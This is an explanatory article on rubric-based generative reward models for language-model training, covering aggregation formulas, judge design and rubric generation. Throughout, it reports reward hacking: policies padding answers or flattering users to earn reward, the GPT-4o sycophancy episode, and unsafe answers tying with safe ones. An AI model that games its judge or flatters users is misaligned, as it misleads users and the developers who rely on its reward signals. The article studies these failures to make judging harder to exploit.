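# Generative reward models with written rubrics: can editable criteria make AI judging more transparent and harder to exploit?

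## What is a generative reward model, and why give it a written rubric?

A generative reward model is a language model that reads an answer from another language model, writes an assessment of it, and then gives a verdict. A training program turns the verdict into a number, called the reward, and uses it to adjust the model that wrote the answer. In many recent systems, the reward model also receives a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for what a good answer should contain or avoid. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give much more weight to advising emergency care than to plain wording.

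Rubrics appeal to developers because people can read and change them. Older reward models output only a number, and people can't read or change the criteria behind it. Much of the argument for rubrics is based on the known failures of these older models.

### Training a model on a reward

After its initial training, a language model mostly continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large base model received the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with fragments of web pages. Reinforcement learning is one of the methods that turn such a model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The developers give the model a prompt and rate its responses with a set of reward signals. They then update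 the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

How a response is rated depends on the task. A short program can check a sum against the known answer or run a piece of code against tests, but it can't check a letter of condolence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) covers such cases in three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to preferences collected from people, and then optimise the first model to score highly on the reward model.

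The human preferences usually come in pairs. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that yields one number per answer, hence the name scalar reward model. To connect numbers with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

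Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split among labellers. If one answer leads by two points, it predicts that about 88% will choose that answer. Training adjusts the model to fit these predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between scores affects the predictions, so a score of 3.7 has no meaning on its own. The model also gives no reasons for its scores.

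Many of the experiments on rubrics update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and scores each. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so an answer gets a positive signal only if it scores above the group's average.

### Reward hacking

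Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or even while making it worse. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training makes any feature of an answer that raises the score more common, whether or not it has value to a reader.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Having people grade the policy at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers held back a tenth for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with three million to three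 billion parameters, on pairs labelled this way. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting point. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces it, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With reinforcement learning, it followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty, which is usually added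 to limit how far the policy drifts, did no more than stopping the run early would, although Gao and his co-authors warned that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

The experiment is limited because its gold model is itself a learned model, so the curves only measure how one model's scores diverge from another's. Human judgement is messier, and the exact constants should not carry over to it. The shape of the curves has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. However, all of Gao's proxies were scalar reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge that works from written criteria would follow a gentler curve.

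### Padding and flattery

Verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers whatever their quality, is one of two forms of undeserved reward that recur throughout the literature on judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested for it with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and placed the rephrased copy before the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in two.

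Those judges are long out of date, and 23 answers is a small sample. Newer measurements suggest that the bias depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges. When the longer answer was merely an expanded version of the shorter one, three judges favoured the longer, Claude slightly favoured the shorter, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When the shorter answer was truncated and the longer one was complete, all five picked the longer at least 88% of the time. Longer answers are sometimes better, so penalising length across the board would also penalise complete answers.

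The harm such a bias does depends on the training method. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, which cancels the error if a judge overrates every answer by the same amount. But if the judge overrates the longest answer in each group, every update pushes the policy towards longer answers.

Sycophancy is flattering the reader, or agreeing with them, at the expense of accuracy. In a well-known case, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

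According to that account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data, so the diagnosis is plausible but unproven.

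The update's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process measured it, so no test could stop the release for breaking that rule.

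### How judging moved into text

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten principles in plain language, called a "constitution". A model compared pairs of answers under these principles. An ordinary scalar reward model was then trained on the first model's choices and on human labels for helpfulness, so the policy still learned from a single number, even though people could read the principles.

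In 2023, Zheng and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of using language models as judges. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The researchers listed explainability as one of the method's advantages because the judge gave reasons along with its scores.

In 2024 several groups began to train models specifically for written judging. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a judge to reason through a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. In one of their examples, a man cancels a cable package that costs $60 a month and takes three streaming services instead, one at $10 and two more that cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The candidate solution overlooked the word "each", priced the pair at $8 instead of $16, and concluded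 that he saves $42 instead of $34. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a number, rated the faulty solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative judge worked out the price of the pair, flagged the faulty step and answered "No", for a score of 0.0015. The researchers chose the example, so it illustrates how written reasoning can help but not how often it does.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) extended the idea from correctness to preference, training a model on its own reasoning so that its verdicts matched those of human labellers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this type of system as one that outputs both a reward and the chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its final output) that led to it. By the end of that year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was already using the approach. It had its model judge answers to open-ended questions for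 the model's own training and combined several judgements by vote (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) put written rules directly into the reward. They had a language model answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether a refusal contained judgmental language, and added the weighted results to a scalar reward model's score during training. In Constitutional AI, the principles shape a dataset, which then shapes a reward model. The researchers avoided this intermediate step because details of the intended behaviour can get lost in it.

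The rubric took its present form a year later, in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on a judge's assessments under it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, their best variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric method, because the test also uses rubrics and the same model, GPT-4o-mini, judged both the training and the test answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, the advantage was up to 7%.

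At least one large developer has since stopped using scalar reward models in post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using a generative reward model instead to evaluate the policy's output on tasks that no program can check. The developers prepared rubric-guided data for these tasks, and a single network served as both policy and judge. They call the resulting scores highly robust, though they were assessing their own system.

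### Two claims for a written rubric

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, name interpretability and controllability among the reasons for training on rubrics. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), puts more emphasis on their range of use, since rubrics make reinforcement learning possible where no answer key exists and can add information about the quality of the reasoning where one does. That advantage is less contentious than the value of rubrics as a safeguard, which depends on whether they make judging more transparent and whether editing them makes it harder to exploit.

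The argument that written criteria make judging more transparent goes back to Constitutional AI. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels or more, and Bai and colleagues pointed out that publishing them would explain little, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of so many labels. A page of principles is short enough to read and understand. Gunjal and colleagues likewise present rubrics as a transparent alternative to "opaque reward modeling". But transparency also requires the judge to apply the criteria as written and to state the reasons that actually determined its verdict. A judge could be given a clear rubric, write a sensible explanation based on it and still score an answer higher because it is longer.

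One argument for written rules is that they are easier to correct than human labels. Mu and colleagues report that in one OpenAI experiment, some labellers ranking answers to people in distress favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Fixing such a fault in a scalar reward model often means relabelling old data or collecting new data. With written rules, a developer can edit a sentence instead, and Mu and colleagues claim "greater control, accuracy and ease of updating" for their method. Bai and colleagues had also hoped to make training objectives faster to change.

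An easily updated rubric reduces the developer's work in making a correction, but the correction doesn't necessarily make the judge harder to exploit. Someone has to notice that the policy is earning reward through padding or flattery and write an anti-gaming criterion that penalises the trick. The judge then has to detect the trick when it appears in a new form, and further training against the edited rubric must not lead the policy to another weakness that earns as much reward. Shan and Shao, who favour rubrics, discuss the exploitation of rubric wording as an unsolved problem.

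Evidence that a rubric makes judging more transparent is therefore weak evidence that it makes judging harder to exploit, and vice versa. A policy might satisfy a rubric by padding its answers even if people understand every line of the rubric. A scalar reward model might resist padding well even if nobody can explain its scores.

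## How does the judge turn a rubric into a reward?

A written rubric becomes a reward in two steps. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and a rule then combines those decisions into the single number that the policy learns from. A developer's edit to the rubric can lose its effect at either step.

### One scoring call

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the complete grading template from its experiments. The judge receives the prompt with any earlier conversation, the policy's answer and a numbered rubric. For each criterion, the judge writes an explanation of why the answer does or doesn't meet it, then a verdict of true or false. Because a language model writes its output in order, putting the explanation first means it can influence the verdict.

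Much of the template deals with how literally to apply a criterion. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, but it doesn't have to include every example the criterion lists. If a criterion calls for practical ways to save electricity "such as" lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, an answer that mentions only the bulbs still passes.

The template also covers criteria that describe faults. For these, the judge has to report whether the description fits the answer, not whether the answer is good. In one of the template's examples, the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the answer is a single sentence about photosynthesis. The correct verdict is "false" because the answer is concise. A judge that returned "true" to signal approval would wrongly penalise the answer for verbosity.

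This template covers the whole rubric in a single call. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, instead makes a separate call for each criterion to prevent halo effects, where a good impression on one criterion raises the verdict on another. Its judge can also return "cannot assess" when an answer contains too little information, and the developer chooses whether that criterion drops out of the score, counts as zero or earns partial credit. With the template from Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge must choose true or false.

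Grading each criterion in a separate call requires many more calls during training. In a sample of 500 prompts from Mahmoud's data, the rubrics averaged about 26 criteria, and the training runs sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Grading those 16 answers takes 16 calls with the combined template and about 415 with one call per criterion. The extra calls may improve accuracy only slightly. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded each criterion separately on a set of medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. However, those answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and halo effects could matter more with a policy that has already learned during training to make a good impression.

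Shan and Shao point out that true-or-false verdicts are easy to combine but coarse. Written critiques carry more information but are hard to convert into a number, and graded levels fall in between. The reward can also use the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion, which separates a confident yes from an uncertain one.

Whatever the format, the reward depends on the judge as well as the rubric, so reading the rubric isn't enough to predict it. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the output of three AI research tools against the same 931 criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. One of the tools, OpenAI's DeepResearch, averaged 0.62 out of 1 with Claude as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini.

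### Judging one answer or comparing two

Mahmoud's template uses pointwise judging, in which the judge grades each answer on its own. A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, much as human labellers do in RLHF.

Pointwise verdicts preserve more information than pairwise preferences. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if a judge applies the same rubric to two answers, their scores also determine which one wins. A preference alone doesn't show which criteria the winner met. A developer who suspects that a policy is earning reward by padding can use pointwise verdicts to see which criteria the padded answers passed.

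Pairwise judging can keep some of that detail. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge compares two answers on one criterion at a time, and a separate step combines the preferences. The argument for this design is that scoring each answer separately discards the contrast between them before the judge has examined it. For example, a judge may struggle to decide whether a single answer is "overly verbose", because the term has no fixed threshold, but may find it easier to say which of two answers uses more words to convey the same content.

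Pairwise judging takes more judge calls than pointwise judging and is prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists position bias among the known weaknesses of language-model judges. A common precaution is to run each comparison in both orders, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when using pairwise judges to compare finished models. During training, a group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 240 calls, while pointwise judging takes 16. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference in both orders would take only 32 calls, but the rewards would then depend on the choice of reference.

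### From verdicts to one number

Gunjal and colleagues distinguish two ways of turning a rubric into a single reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a program computes a weighted sum. Mahmoud and colleagues use this version:

R = (sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / sum of |w| over all criteria

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the answer fits the criterion's description and 0 if it doesn't. Positive criteria describe something desirable, so the answer earns their weight when g is 1. Negative criteria describe a fault, so the answer earns their weight when g is 0. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 for rubrics of any length. In the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on, every weight was positive, so the part of the formula for negative criteria had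 no effect.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch) uses a different formula, which subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the total positive weight and raises any negative result to zero. Let S be the positive weight an answer earns minus the weight of its faults, P the total positive weight and N the total negative weight. Mahmoud's formula equals (S + N) / (P + N), and *Autorubric*'s equals S / P unless S is negative. For a given prompt, both rise linearly with S, so GRPO's rescaling within each group gives the policy the same signal from both, even though *Autorubric*'s formula looks harsher because padded answers visibly lose points. The signals differ only when penalties exceed the points earned. *Autorubric* gives all such answers zero, so removing one fault doesn't raise the reward if the total stays at or below zero.

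In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria, each labeled by importance, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues prompt the judge to consider the criteria "holistically" and output only the rating. Implicit aggregation gave them their best results overall. They found that fixed weighted sums offer more control and are easier to interpret, but "can be brittle".

Explicit aggregation lets a developer trace a reward back to individual verdicts and calculate the effect of a new weight. With implicit aggregation, the developer can still read the rubric but can't see from the output how the judge used it. Changing a label from "optional" to "essential" might alter the rating a great deal or not at all, and the developer has to test the change to find out. Single ratings also tend to cluster on a few values, as Rao and Callison-Burch note, which produces ties. If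 every answer in a group gets the same rating, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

### Adding a penalty for padding

The weighted sum lets a developer calculate what an edit needs to achieve. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The rubric gives 5 points for advising them to blot the stain, 3 for suggesting a test on a hidden patch and 2 for explaining when to call a professional. Answer A is short and covers blotting and testing, so it scores 8/10, or 0.80. Answer B covers all three but buries them in repetition, and scores 1.00. The developer sees that training favours B and adds a negative criterion, "The answer is padded".

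| Weight of the padding criterion | Answer A (short) | Answer B (padded) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such criterion | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | B |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.71 | A |

B leads by the 2 points it earned for mentioning a professional, so the penalty has to exceed 2. The required penalty rises with any other points the padding earns. If the extra text also helped B meet two more criteria worth 2 points each, B would lead by 6 points and a penalty of 4 would no longer be enough.

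Published rubrics don't always give faults that much weight. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write their rubrics, using a prompt that allowed weights of up to 5 for desirable features but only −1 or −2 for "pitfalls" (common mistakes). In the rug example, penalties of that size would leave B ahead or level. For training with explicit aggregation, the researchers gave faults far more weight by replacing the numbers with fixed values for each category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. But the policy scored 37.2% on a HealthBench sample whether or not the pitfall criteria were included in training. The researchers suggest that the generated pitfalls may not have been specific enough to penalise real faults.

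A heavier penalty helps only if the judge detects the fault often enough. Suppose the judge detects B's padding with probability p and never wrongly penalizes A. At a weight of 4, A scores 0.86. B scores 0.71 when the judge detects the padding and 1.00 when it doesn't, so its average is (10 + 4(1 − p)) / 14. B still scores higher on average whenever p is below 0.5. If the judge detects the padding 40% of the time, for instance, B averages 0.89. In general, A scores higher on average only if the penalty's weight multiplied by p is greater than 2.

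Detection rates can be very low. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, in part by asking it to classify the length of the response. The model identified 70% of the responses that were too brief but only 14% of the verbose ones. At that rate, the padding penalty in the rug example would need a weight above 14, more than all the positive criteria combined. The figure may not carry over to other judges or rubrics, because the dataset is small and choosing among length categories is a different task from answering yes or no about padding. It is still a good reason to measure detection before trusting a weight.

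Raising the weight to make up for poor detection also increases the penalty from false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags A with probability f, A wins on average only when the weight multiplied by (p − f) is greater than 2. With p at 0.14 and f at 0.10, the weight would have to exceed 50. Most of the reward would then depend on a verdict that barely distinguishes padded answers from concise ones.

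The value of p can also change during training. A padded answer receives a reward of 1.00 if the judge misses the padding and 0.71 if the judge catches it, so training favours the kinds of padding the judge misses. A detection rate measured before training may therefore overstate how often the judge catches padding later.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe the same problem for every criterion in a rubric. They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score when an answer meets the criterion minus the average when it doesn't. For true-or-false verdicts, this is p − f. A criterion's influence is its assigned weight multiplied by its gain, so two criteria with equal weights have unequal influence if their gains differ.

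On a dataset with known correct verdicts, a Mistral-7B judge had an average gain of 0.71 for yes-or-no scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across criteria. At the average gain, a padding penalty of weight 4 has an effective weight of 2.8, enough to overcome B's two-point lead if the judge applies the other criteria perfectly. At one standard deviation below the average, its effective weight is about 1.4, so B stays ahead.

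Fan and colleagues tried rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain, using the correct verdicts to calculate the adjustment. With the judge's raw scores, this reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores.

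Fan and colleagues explain the result by splitting the difference in reward between two answers into three parts: the difference in how many criteria each meets, the effect of unequal gains, and random error. Unequal gains can make the ranking more accurate as well as less. On the first dataset, the raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favoured the better answer and 86.4% when they worked against it. The researchers therefore propose limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers, rather than making all the gains equal.

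### Objections to the weighted sum

A weighted sum lets points from one criterion make up for a low score on another, however well the weights are chosen. Several papers from 2026 treat this as a flaw in the method. *Focal Reward* (2026) keeps the rubric and the judge fixed to study aggregation on its own, and notes that earlier work mostly tried to improve the rubric or the judge.

Under Mahmoud's formula, a rubric published by Gunjal and colleagues can give an unsafe answer the same score as a safe one. The rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction can cause complications. The rubric's weights add up to 23, including a one-point penalty for giving the full amount without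 mentioning the risk. One answer could apply the standard formula (5 points), restate the patient's data (3), call the acidosis severe and in need of caution (2), and then recommend all 780 mEq. A short answer could give the safe dose (5), explain why it is only a partial correction (4), and avoid the penalty (1). Both would score 10/23, or 0.43.

With the category weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the safe answer would win 0.49 to 0.38. But the rubric also has a criterion for showing the calculation before noting the lower dose. If the judge overlooked the part about the lower dose and credited the unsafe answer, that one lenient verdict would make the unsafe answer win under both sets of weights.

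*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) criticises the sum for treating all gains as "mutually compensatory". It proposes setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. In the bicarbonate case, the unsafe answer would score zero, but so would the short, safe one, because the rubric also marks the formula as essential. The policy would then learn nothing from comparing them. Such a strict rule also makes a mistaken label or verdict much more harmful.

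Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, object that a sum treats criteria as independent when some make sense only if others hold. An answer shouldn't earn full credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. Their method, GEAR, uses a graph of these dependencies to reduce a criterion's score when its precondition is doubtful. For a criterion with one precondition, the adjusted score is:

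adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

A criterion's adjusted score is p × (q + (1 − q) × λ), where p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the score of its precondition, and λ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if the precondition fails. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies. If use of evidence scores 0.9 but factual grounding, a strong prerequisite, scores only 0.25, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.36.

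A seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with the ordinary weighted sum averaged 66.4 across medical, writing and legal benchmarks, while one trained with GEAR averaged 72.6. A strict version, in which a failed precondition cancels the credit entirely, reached only 64.0. The three methods ranked in the same order with an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy. Modelling dependencies between criteria therefore seems worthwhile, but an all-or-nothing rule can perform worse than the weighted sum.

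*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the most direct test of aggregation. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the edits changed a weighted-sum reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, roughly as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

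They then trained a four-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics. To measure how appropriate its answers were, a language model graded them against physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Before this training, the policy scored 54.1. Training with a weighted sum lowered the score to 26.0, and training with different weights gave 25.3. Keeping the wording of every criterion but giving credit only when an answer met all the criteria in a group raised the score to 34.9. In science, where the weighted sum caused a smaller loss, regrouping the same criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. Aggregation therefore explains part of the loss in medicine, but even the better methods left the policy well below its starting score.

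Implicit aggregation, which asks the judge for a single overall rating, reached 36.7 with the same medical criteria, almost the same as the 36.8 of ProRubric, the method designed to solve the problem. In this test, the single rating protected the policy better than the weighted sum did, but it also removed the record of which criteria had earned the reward. This complicates the choice for developers who want a rubric to provide both transparency and protection against exploitation.

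## Who writes the criteria, and how is the judge trained to apply them?

No method of combining verdicts can make up for a rubric that leaves out what matters. Training requires rubrics for thousands of prompts, and developers obtain them in four ways. Experts can write a rubric for each prompt, developers can apply one general list of criteria to every prompt, a separate model can generate a rubric for each prompt, or the judge can write its own principles before it judges. The choice affects cost and accuracy and determines how much of the standard people can read and edit before training starts.

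### Experts and general lists

Experts like the physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics can include requirements that a patient wouldn't know to ask for, such as a warning about two medicines that interact. But *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes expert rubrics as costly and difficult to scale.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work writing criteria by hand can take. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, a senior reviewer merged the two versions, and a final check removed contradictions and overlaps. They did this for 1,147 pairs of answers. The three training sets in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* are much larger, with between about 9,600 and 55,600 examples each.

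A general list, such as the principles of Constitutional AI, avoids most of this work, and a single edit changes the standard for every prompt. But a list that has to fit every prompt can't include the right dose of a drug or the word limit in a particular request. The judge has to interpret "helpful" or "accurate" in each case, and people can't check that interpretation by reading the list.

### Judges that write their own principles

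In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, published in April 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University proposed training the judge to write principles for each case. They first checked whether principles help. They had GPT-4o write principles and score answers under them, then kept only the principles that had led to correct scores. On a difficult set of chat comparisons, Google's Gemma-2-27B chose the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 percentage points from the filtered ones. On a test of instruction following, neither model benefited from its own principles.

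The researchers concluded that good principles help but that models don't reliably write them on their own. Their remedy, self-principled critique tuning, trains a single model to read a prompt and one or more answers, write principles that suit them, critique each answer under those principles and score it from 1 to 10.

Training started with examples of good judgements. The researchers sampled several judgements for each prompt and discarded those that failed to give the best answer the highest score. They also dropped prompts on which every attempt succeeded, because these were too easy. The judge rarely succeeded on some prompts, so they collected extra judgements after telling it which answer was best. They then fine-tuned the judge on the judgements that remained. When told the best answer, the judge sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

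The judge is then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. It writes several complete judgements of the same answers. A judgement gets a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer strictly above all the others and −1 if it doesn't. When there is only one answer, its score must match the known correct score. The principles are not graded directly, but a principle becomes more common if the judgements that contain it tend to be right.

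The trained judge can also score the same answers repeatedly, with new principles each time, and a program adds up the scores. With 32 judgements, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, which separates answers more finely than a single score out of 10. The researchers also trained a "meta" reward model to predict which judgements are correct, so that only the half rated most likely to be correct counts towards the total.

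The resulting judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, averaged 69.9% across four sets of benchmark scores with one judgement per case. Using 32 judgements raised the average to 71.0%, and adding the meta reward model raised it to 72.8%. GPT-4o averaged 71.3%. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the principle-writing step, the single-judgement average fell to 67.5%.

The advantage over a scalar reward model was smaller. A scalar model built on the same Gemma base and trained on all the compatible data averaged 68.6%. It scored lower than DeepSeek-GRM on one benchmark (57.9% against 69.0%) but higher on questions with checkable answers (66.7% against 59.8%).

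Principles that the judge writes itself seem to make it somewhat more accurate, but they give a developer less control. The judge writes them after seeing the answers and may write different ones next time, so the developer has no fixed document to correct before training. The best result also depends on the meta reward model, a scalar model that discards judgements without explanation.

RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, May 2025) also uses reinforcement learning to encourage detailed reasoning before a verdict. In tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, its two 7-billion-parameter versions averaged 61.7% and 59.4% across ten benchmark scores, and its two 14-billion-parameter versions averaged 69.9% and 71.7%. The long reasoning makes the judge slow. The smaller versions took 171 and 260 seconds to judge 100 prompts. JudgeLRM, another reasoning judge of the same size, took 26 seconds but averaged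 only 53.8%.

### Models that write rubrics for a separate judge

A separate generator can write a rubric from the prompt alone, before any answer exists. A developer can then store, read and correct the rubric. OpenRubrics is a large collection of rubrics for training such generators.

Liu, Xu and colleagues built their rubric dataset mostly from existing pairs of answers with a label for the better one. They showed a language model the prompt, both answers and the label, and asked for criteria that would explain the preference. The model wrote "hard rules" for requirements stated in the prompt and "principles" for general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judged the pair using its own rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the label. They then trained a generator to produce these rubrics from the prompt alone and a judge to choose between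 answers using the rubric.

In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges preferred a longer answer that broke the limit. The generated rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, and the judge using it chose the shorter answer. A case like this favours rubrics because the requirement is explicit and easy to check.

The researchers report that their eight-billion-parameter judge, Rubric-RM, beats comparable models by 8.4 percentage points, scoring 70.1 against 61.7 for the best seven-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Part of the gain may come from the base model, since Rubric-RM is built on Qwen-3 and that version of RM-R1 on the older Qwen-2.5. A fairer comparison is with Qwen-3-8B itself, which averaged 57.7 when prompted, without further training, to write rubrics and judge by them. Training on OpenRubrics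 therefore added 12.4 points, but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better rubrics from that of a better-trained judge.

A rubric can pass the filter by producing the right verdict for the wrong reason. If labellers preferred an answer merely because it was longer, a criterion that rewards "thorough detail" would match their choice and be kept. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the underlying models and data.

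Several of the same researchers went on to train the generator and the judge together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call the system Rubric-ARM. After a warm-up on example rubrics and judgements, training alternates between the two models:

- **Judge:** The generator stays fixed and supplies one rubric for each pair of answers. The judge earns a reward for choosing the answer that the label marks as better, and a further reward for following the required format, which includes an explanation for every criterion.
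- **Generator:** The judge stays fixed. The generator earns a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the labelled answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Updating the judge and the rubric generator at once would make training unstable, because each would be learning from the other while the other keeps changing. Xu and colleagues train the judge first and give a mathematical argument for this order. With the rubric fixed, the noise in the judge's training signal depends only on whether its verdict is correct, and is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct verdict. When the generator is learning, differences between the rubrics it tries add more noise. The argument assumes that the generator's updates are large enough relative to the judge's, which the researchers consider a mild condition.

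Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the same ten scores, 4.7 points above Rubric-RM. The evidence for training the judge first is weaker than the averages suggest. Reversing the order lowered the average by 2.4 points, but about 1.75 of those points came from one test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4. The reversed order did slightly better on four of the other nine scores. The instruction-following test also seems unstable, since the untrained Qwen-3-8B baseline scored 8.1 on it in the OpenRubrics paper and 21.9 in the Rubric-ARM paper.

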